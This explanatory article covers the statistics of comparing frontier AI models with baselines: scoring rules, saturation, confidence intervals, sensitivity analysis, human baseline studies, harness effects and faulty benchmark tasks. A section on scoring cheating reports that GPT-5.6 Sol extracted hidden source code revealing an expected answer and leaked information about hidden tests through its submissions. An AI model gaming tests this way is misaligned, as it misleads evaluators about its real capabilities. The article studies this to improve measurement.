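# Comparing frontier AI models with baselines: benchmarks over time, sensitivity analysis and risk models

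## What a capability comparison consists of

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A capability comparison sets a model's result beside a baseline, which may be human performance, an earlier model's result, the level a past trend would predict, or the outcome people reach without AI. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, that a score usually has no inherent meaning. A score of 60%, for example, could be strong or weak depending on the baseline.

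### The parts of a comparison

A model's name does not fully identify what an evaluator tested. Two cloud providers can offer the same model with different capabilities because one stores its parameters at lower numerical precision or accepts shorter inputs. Many models also have adjustable reasoning effort, and some refuse tasks they could complete. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to record the provider, the reasoning effort and the state of the safeguards.

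A benchmark uses a sample of tasks to estimate a broader ability, such as a few hundred graduate-level science questions to estimate how well a model answers such questions in general. The score is weak evidence of that ability if the questions cover only a small part of the subject, or if the answers were in the model's training data.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get the model's best performance. With too little elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. Tuning prompts on the test questions themselves inflates the score, so the International Network recommends three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on 70 to 80%, and compute the reported score on the remaining 20 to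 30%. Whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the comparison. A common prompt keeps conditions the same, but it may suit one model badly and so reveal little about that model's limits.

The same model can get different scores under different scoring rules. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. It scores 60% on average if it gets one attempt per task, but 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 97%, if it gets credit when at least one of four attempts succeeds. The single-attempt score describes how reliable the model is, while the four-attempt score is relevant to a user who can recognise a correct answer and discard the rest. Either rule is defensible, but a comparison needs to apply the same one to the model and the baseline.

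After scoring a model, an evaluator compares the score with a baseline and draws a claim from the difference. *New Report* (2026), statistical guidance on AI evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a narrow claim about accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from a broader one about accuracy across all similar questions. The broader claim is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have produced a different score. Two models can differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is too little evidence to rank them on similar questions in general. Evaluators do better to choose between the claims before the test, and NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) accordingly places defining objectives before running the test and analysing the results.

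### Four baselines

Take an invented benchmark of 400 programming tasks on which a new model scores 60%.

| Baseline | Question | Invented reference figure | Reading of the 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Can it do what people do? | Experienced programmers complete 75% | Below experienced people |
| An earlier model | Is it better? | Its predecessor scored 55% | Five points better, unless chance explains the gap |
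| A past trend | Is it ahead of expectation? | The trend predicts 66% for this date | The best score so far, yet behind the trend |
| The outcome without AI | What difference does it make? | Programmers complete 75% alone and 78% with the model | Three points of uplift for this group |

The human baseline depends on which people the evaluator recruits and on the time and tools they get. If newcomers to programming complete 20% of the tasks, the model that trailed the experts, at 60%, scores three times as high as the newcomers. Human baseline studies are meant to settle these choices. Time horizons include the human baseline in the unit of measurement, because they rate a model by the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes people.

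An earlier model is the easiest baseline to control, since the evaluator can often rerun it on the same tasks with the same harness. But the comparison measures only relative progress, so a model that scores five points higher than a poor one may still be poor.

A trend baseline requires more judgment from the analyst, who has to choose which past models to include and what shape of line to fit to them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best models available at each time improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own capability scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A new model can score higher than every earlier model and still be evidence of a slowdown if it scores below the trend.

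Measuring the outcome without AI requires a different experiment. Uplift is how much access to the model changes what people achieve, or changes a risk, usually compared with the status quo, such as an internet search. In the table, uplift is 78% minus 75%, or 3 percentage points, and the model's own 60% is not used. For newcomers, the same model might raise completion from 20% to 55%. Quantitative risk models, which combine estimated factors into a probability of harm or an expected loss, need this baseline because some of the harm would occur anyway.

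### Saturation and the logistic curve

Over time, benchmarks stop distinguishing between the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest level observed on it. The paper rated 29 of the 60 text benchmarks it examined as highly or very highly saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference to saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

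Models can exceed human level on a benchmark without saturating it. If people score 75% and the leading models range from 78% to 92%, the benchmark still ranks the models. Similar scores among the leading models don't always mean saturation either. If five models are stuck at 30%, that is what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new training method may spread the scores out again.

The logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, describes why a test loses its power to separate models. Ho and colleagues use it to relate a benchmark score to the capability of the model, *C*, and the difficulty of the benchmark, *D*:

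score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope *a* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. With *a* = 1, a model 0.41 units above the difficulty scores 60%. A successor one unit more capable scores about 80% and completes roughly 80 more of the 400 tasks. If the first model instead scores 99%, the same one-unit improvement raises the score to 99.6%, a gain of two or three tasks that a few faulty questions could hide.

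The curve is just as flat at the bottom. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out in its account of the method that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%. According to Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, while the much later o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense.

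No single test spans the years from GPT-2 to the present. Longitudinal benchmarking, which measures successive models on a common scale, therefore has to link each old test to its replacement before the old one saturates. The link comes from models tested on both, whose scores show how much harder the new test is. Using one scale also assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues state that this assumption is false and adopt it for simplicity.

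### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

The 60% came from 400 tasks, and another 400 of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. For tasks scored right or wrong, Miller gives the standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, as √(s(1 − s)/n), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of independent tasks. Here it is 2.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, runs from about 55% to 65%.

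The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that over many valid uses, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. They stress the word "valid" because the guarantee holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

The uncertainty in the gap between two models depends on how their scores are compared. If the newer model's 60% and its predecessor's 55% are treated as separate results, the interval for the five-point difference runs from −1.8 to +11.8 points, so the predecessor might be just as good. But both models attempted the same tasks, so their scores can be subtracted task by task, as Miller recommends. This removes much of the variation that comes from some tasks being harder for both models. If the two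 models' task scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to between +0.2 and +9.8 points, which excludes zero without any extra testing.

Some quantities, such as the slope of a fitted trend, have no convenient formula for the standard error. For these, analysts use the bootstrap, which re-estimates the result on resampled data. In the invented example, a computer draws 400 tasks at random from the original 400, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on that sample, repeats the procedure until it has 10,000 scores, and takes their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses this procedure and cautions that adding resamples does not add data. One of its test sets has only 45 questions, so a score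 of 60% has an interval of about 14 points on either side, regardless of the number of resamples.

Related items have to be resampled together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, contains 1,200 paired comparisons in 200 groups of six, and the comparisons in each group share the same background literature and proposals. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons widened the intervals for its four models by 11 to 27%, though the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The correction can be much larger, as on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

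A model's answers to the same question can also vary by chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistical software library, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Evaluators can average over several attempts at each question, but many run each system only once. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) is unusually explicit that its uncertainty intervals therefore reflect the choice of questions but not variation between runs.

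### Three forms of sensitivity analysis

Sampling error shrinks as tasks and attempts accumulate, but errors in the assumptions do not. If the answer key contains mistakes, or the harness handicaps one model, running ten times as many tasks will produce a narrower interval around the wrong value. Confidence intervals usually leave such errors out, so analysts look for them with sensitivity analysis, in which they change the assumptions, data or model behind a result and see how much the result changes. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses the term more strictly, to mean finding which inputs make a result uncertain. It calls measuring how uncertain the result is "uncertainty analysis".

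The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and holds the rest fixed. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of methods in investment modelling, this is the only form most practitioners outside the speciality know. Suppose an analyst wants to know how long the best models will take to reach a level 2.2 units above today's on the scale of Ho and colleagues. At 0.55 units a year, they would take four years. Varying the rate across its 95% interval, 0.45 to 0.67, gives 3.3 to 4.9 years. If the distance is also uncertain, varying it from 1.65 to 2.75 units while holding the rate at 0.55 gives 3.0 to 5.0 years.

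Changing one input can substantially alter a published finding. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues uses the square root of the number of questions, so that very large benchmarks do not look unsaturated merely because of their size. For example, if the leading model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the benchmark's saturation is "high" with the square root but "very low", at the opposite end of the scale, with the full count. When the researchers used the full count for their 60 benchmarks, the ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. They report that most of the moves were to a neighbouring category. Even so, the order of the benchmarks is a more robust result than the count of 29.

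A second form changes the statistical model. The four-year estimate was based on a straight line. If the annual gain instead grows by a fifth each year, the AI models reach the level in 3.2 years, and if it shrinks by a fifth each year, they take 7.2. Both figures fall outside the range of 3.3 to 4.9 years implied by the interval for the rate, because that interval was calculated assuming a straight line. Saltelli and colleagues note that different teams can build completely different models from the same data and reach different conclusions.

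The third form varies all the inputs together. A short distance with a fast rate gives 2.5 years, and a long distance with a slow rate gives 6.1. Varying one input at a time misses both cases, and it misses more combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs, it leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. Analysts therefore draw values for every input at once, thousands of times, and study the spread of the results. They can also estimate how much of that spread comes from each input. In the example, if all distances in the range are equally likely, roughly two-thirds of the variation comes from the distance and the rest from the rate, so better information about the distance would reduce the uncertainty more.

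Someone still has to choose the ranges. Saltelli and colleagues, citing the econometrician Edward Leamer, say one reason modellers avoid this third form is that ranges that reflect the real uncertainty may produce an answer too wide to be useful. That tempts modellers to narrow the ranges until the answer looks better, and Saltelli and colleagues want analysts to check for this whenever a result bears on policy.

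## How human performance is measured for comparison

The experienced programmers who completed 75% of the tasks in the invented benchmark would have scored differently with less time, lower pay or no internet access. Measuring human performance takes its own experiment, and many published ones are weak. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reviews 115 human baselines. It provides a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline study, based on the AI evaluation literature and on how psychology, economics and political science measure differences between groups of people. The paper used the checklist to assess the 115 baselines and found most of the comparisons between people and AI not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and others gave people and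 models tasks that only seemed to be the same.

### From recruitment to reporting

The first step in a baseline study is to choose which people to compare the model with. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample covering all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach.

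Experts are usually the more informative comparison for a test of dangerous biological knowledge, but the term "expert" is vague. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state the experts' fields and their education or professional experience. Without these details, readers can't tell how relevant the experts' knowledge is to the threat.

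The recruited sample then has to resemble the chosen population. *Think Fast* (2026), which timed people on 12 families of benchmark tasks, recruited them through its researchers' professional networks. This is convenient but probably yields people much like the researchers. Online platforms reach a broader group, but participants' effort is less even. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and collected 20 attempts at each problem. The results varied widely even after attention checks, often because some participants tried harder than others. The researchers therefore used the 80th-percentile score on each problem as "human" performance. This excludes honest failures along with careless attempts, so the figure is higher than a typical participant's score.

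The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. McCaslin and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, recommend estimating this number with a power calculation. In their hypothetical example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 72%. A model that scores 60% is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the experts, and running the model more times would not narrow the experts' interval.

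People and models should also get the same instructions, response format and tools. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation gave both the same opening text and list of possible actions in its study for ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. Identical conditions are often impractical because people may need a survey form where the model needs plain text, and evaluators sometimes shorten the human test to save money. McCaslin and colleagues want evaluators to disclose such differences. For example, experts who answer only the questions in their own field take an easier test than a model that answers all of them.

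Evaluators measuring human performance now have to decide whether to allow AI assistance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on building AI agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model used by the AI agent in the comparison. The stronger of the two human attempts beat the agent on most tasks, which is evidence about what a person adds to the model but does not show how an unaided person would have done. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, let its 24 experts use AI to write their code but not to design the experiments or interpret the results. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field.

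That preparation is a form of elicitation, which people need as much as models do. Participants who are bored, rushed or badly paid produce a low baseline, which makes a model look more capable, or more dangerous, than it is. McCaslin and colleagues therefore require a report to give the time limit and the resources available. To earn full marks under their standard, the report must also describe the incentives and how long people spent on a typical question.

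The report should give the same kind of summary statistic for people as for the model, with a measure of uncertainty for each. Developers who have no human baseline need to explain why. For example, testing people may be illegal or too expensive, or earlier models may already have far outscored the experts. In that case, McCaslin and colleagues ask for another reference point, such as a threshold of concern agreed by specialists. They accept a comparison with a more capable model if the developer's own model is not at the frontier, but warn that as the comparison models improve, each new model can look unremarkable while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

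### METR's contractors and their completion times

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, mostly needs completion times from its human participants, since it measures models by their time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the original study, for which METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. On HCAST, the largest of the three sets of tasks, they worked in the same software environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR paid bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other participants.

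These participants were skilled but new to the work. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. For example, someone who maintains software remembers its past bugs, knows where things are in the code, and can judge whether a quick patch will do. METR designs its tasks to need little context, but when its researchers reviewed 50 recordings, they found that participants spent over a quarter of their time looking up relevant information, such as how to do a routine network operation. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants often spent much of their time reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer.

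To see how much context matters, METR gave contractors real issues from one of its own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the project could accept it. Only four issues have times for both groups, so the ratio is imprecise, but the gap is large. The AI agents' success rates on these issues were consistent with what the contractors' times would predict and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

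METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need much less time. METR's contractors are probably more skilled than the average software engineer, who would therefore need longer. One of the paper's main authors acknowledges in a later note for METR that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster than the contractors.

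When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the combined time is about 2.5 hours.

| | Calculation | Result | If the slowest takes 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | ∛(1 × 2 × 8) | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | (1 + 2 + 8) / 3 | 3.7 hours | 6.3 hours |

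The arithmetic mean is 46% higher than the geometric mean, and one slow person raises it much more. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve and a few of the times are very long. They also found that the geometric mean predicts the models' success better. The arithmetic mean is more natural for estimating what the work costs, since the three people have to be paid for 11 hours in total.

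The later note estimates that using the arithmetic mean on METR's real data would raise the averages by about 25%. It is unsurprising that this gap is smaller than in the invented case, because most tasks have few human attempts and the two means are identical when only one person has succeeded. The choice of mean still matters when comparing studies. *Think Fast* uses the arithmetic mean of correct attempts, so it would report a longer task time than METR would from the same set of unequal times.

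Both studies leave out failed attempts. For METR, this excluded almost half of the attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems, because only 286 of the 558 succeeded. Suppose a fourth person in the invented example gives up after 10 hours. METR's method still rates the task at 2.5 hours, although this person would have needed more than 10. Even if the person had been about to finish, the geometric mean of the four times would be 3.6 hours.

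Dropping failures thus makes tasks look shorter than they are. A model that completes the task gets credit for 2.5 hours of work when it should get more, so its measured capability is too low. Kwa and colleagues expect the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so they have less confidence in those ratings. They had no human baseline for 21 of the 169 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates instead.

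Counting every failure would create a different error. Some contractors lacked the expertise for a task, and some seem to have been interrupted or bored. The bonuses also made it profitable to guess quickly or to abandon a hard task for one that was more likely to pay. If someone leaves after ten minutes for better-paid work, their attempt is little evidence of how long the task takes. When Kwa and colleagues measured the contractors as they measure models, counting failures, the contractors succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, a figure the researchers consider artificially low, although METR was paying the contractors to work for up to eight hours.

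Survival analysis, a statistical method, can account for failed attempts by treating each one as showing only that the task takes longer than the time spent. The METR note acknowledges that this would lengthen the estimates. The usual versions assume that people who stop early would have needed about as long as those who continue. Contractors who quit because they can see that a task is hard violate that assumption, so the correction would probably still be too small. Random variation in human times is a separate problem, which affects the long-run trend much less than it affects the rating of a single task.

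### "Better than humans" on ARC-AGI-2

In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, it listed human scores of 60% for the average of its "human panel" and 100% for "at least 2 humans". It also offered a grand prize for a score above 85% in its contest. A system scoring just above 85% would beat the panel average but fall short of the 100% listed for "at least 2 humans".

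*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports several averages for human performance. Its 407 participants, who came from varied professions, worked alone at computers in 90-minute sessions. They succeeded in 62% of their attempts at the candidate puzzles, many of which never entered the benchmark. On the puzzles selected for the benchmark, the average was 66% with all attempts pooled and 75% with attempts aggregated by task. These figures may understate what the participants could do, because any puzzle they looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt, and the payment scheme gave them a reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easy ones. They were paid $115 to $150 for the session plus $5 for each correct task.

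The 100% figure follows from how the researchers built the benchmark, because they removed every evaluation task that fewer than two people had solved. This shows that some people without special training can solve each remaining task, but not that most people can. If only a fifth of the population can solve a task and ten people try it, there is a 62% chance that at least two will succeed and the task will stay in the benchmark.

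Up to ten members of the public tried each task, and different people solved different puzzles, so their combined score could reach 100% without any individual scoring 100%. The solvers never met as a group, although the news site The Decoder reported that "a panel of 10 experts" had reached 100%.

A hypothetical example shows how much the possible baselines can differ. Five people try the same ten puzzles and solve 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 of them, and each puzzle is solved by exactly three of the five.

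| Baseline | Score | A model that solves 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 60% | Better |
| Best person | 80% | Worse |
| Panel, counting puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Worse |

A model that solved nine would beat every individual in the group and still fall short of the panel. ARC-AGI-2's human study can't supply the middle row, the highest individual score. Each participant attempted a different random selection of the 1,848 candidate grids, about 33 on average, so the top scorer might have had easy puzzles. For the older ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who took the same private test scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task.

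The best-person and panel baselines also tend to rise as more people take part, but the average does not. On ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8% of the public tasks had been solved by at least one of the roughly ten online participants who tried each task, and expected that a thousand participants would have solved more. If a fifth of people can solve a puzzle, the chance of at least one success is 36% with two people and 89% with ten. Crediting a panel this way resembles crediting a model when any one of several attempts succeeds. On ARC-AGI-2, a model and each person get two attempts per task, so a comparison with the panel sets the model's two attempts against as many as twenty.

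ARC-AGI-3 has the same gap between what somebody can do and what people usually do. Each environment (ARC Prize's term for a game) was beaten by at least two of the 458 participants. But in the 25 environments with public results, only 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended in a complete solution. A model's score also depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player as the standard, but switched to the median player on each level after finding that one lucky early choice could set a standard that skill alone could not match.

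Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms, which avoids having to choose a single person or panel for comparison. As a demanding standard, they prefer the 99th percentile to the sample's top score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on every ability would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of what people can do.

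## Keeping conditions and scoring the same across models

An evaluator can attribute a gap between two models' scores to the models only if nothing else that affects the scores differed. Comparing two models looks easier than comparing a model with people, because the same software can run both models on the same tasks, but the harness, computing budget, scoring rule and task set can still differ. The answers may also have been in one model's training data. In one 2026 case, changing only the harness raised a model's score by 36 percentage points.

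### Harness and computing budget

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two widely quoted scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with a "Standard" harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models.

The harnesses differ in what they carry over between moves. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and summarises the conversation when it grows too long, which is called compaction.

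The two quoted scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, "max" for the 62.7% and "high" for the 99.9%. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting separates the effect of the harness from the effect of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
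| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Going from low to max adds 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one point with the Provider Adapter, where scores are already close to 100%. More effort can also cost less. With the Standard harness, the run at max effort cost $26,098, while the run with no reasoning cost $49,791. Giving two models the same effort setting therefore doesn't guarantee that they have the same computing budget.

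According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's came from a different one. Astra still scores far higher when both models use the Standard harness, but its lead is 55 points instead of 92, so the comparison overstated it by about two-thirds.

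OpenAI had already objected to ARC Prize's harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), because it discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT, so it considers them the right ones for a comparison.

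ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent basis for comparing companies' models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. Using the same harness can still disadvantage some models, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more without it than other models do. But if only OpenAI's models run with a custom harness, their lead over a competitor may come from the harness. Comparing the best that each company can offer would require giving every model its own provider's memory features. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

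ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a maze solver and a program to predict the guards' movements. The people in ARC Prize's human study had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Fixed computing limits cause a similar problem. Epoch AI gives each model a maximum number of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, for each FrontierMath problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch raised this limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly exceeding it. A limit that never affects an older model can cut off a newer one that reasons for longer, so using the same limit for both may understate the improvement. After the change, Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models,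 so comparing one of them with a model it didn't rerun would mix results from two different limits.

Giving a model extra attempts also uses more computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's hardest problems. The model scored 13% each time but solved somewhat different problems, and counting a problem as solved if either run succeeded raised the score to 17%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before* reports the same 17% for the newer GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting. An evaluator who gave the older model two attempts and the newer one only one would see no improvement.

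Several conditions often differ at once. OpenAI's FrontierMath results for o3 and o3-mini differed from Epoch's. Epoch was not involved in OpenAI's tests, so it could only suggest that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or that the results may have differed because the two used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch).

### Scoring attempts that involve cheating

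A scoring rule can greatly affect a comparison even when the evaluator applies it to every model. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to one task. In another task, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

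METR used the same attempts to calculate Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. This horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

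The choice affects how Sol ranks against other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of over 270 hours would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Each way of scoring cheating attempts assumes something about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 4 honestly, fails 10 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 29% if the evaluator leaves them out, and 50% if they count as successes.

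Counting runs in which a model cheated as failures is too harsh if it took shortcuts on tasks it could have solved, while counting them as successes is too generous if it cheated because it was stuck. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those six tasks as on the other 14, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard ones. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

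An advantage of METR's standard rule is that METR also applied it to earlier models. But the rule lowers the score of a model that cheats often more than that of an equally capable model that rarely cheats, and it applies only to cheating that METR detects. METR believes the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test.

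METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The trend is weak evidence for this, because the test should have been able to detect a model that departed from it. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

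Technical failures need a scoring rule too. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts. Epoch sent the affected attempts straight to scoring, which usually marked them wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If all 8 affected attempts had succeeded, it would have scored 19%.

### Faulty tasks and corrected benchmarks

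SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by asking software engineers to filter out faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many faults remained.

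OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a working solution fails if it uses a different name.

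The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If these are practically impossible without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure real improvement. The audit is less informative about tasks that are too easy to pass, since it covered only tasks that o3 often failed.

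OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter flagged 286 of the public tasks as potentially broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks it missed would add to the total.

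Some of the faults lower scores, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others raise them. If the tests barely check the requested feature, an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so for 4.1%. Models can also pass some broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% record came from broken tasks.

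Faulty tasks can change the ranking of models if they affect some models more than others. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, so that no model can solve them. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 63%, and one that solves 80% scores 56%. The faults reduce the gap from 10 points to 7 but leave the order unchanged. But if the weaker model has instead memorised the answers to a third of the broken tasks, it scores 66% and overtakes the stronger one.

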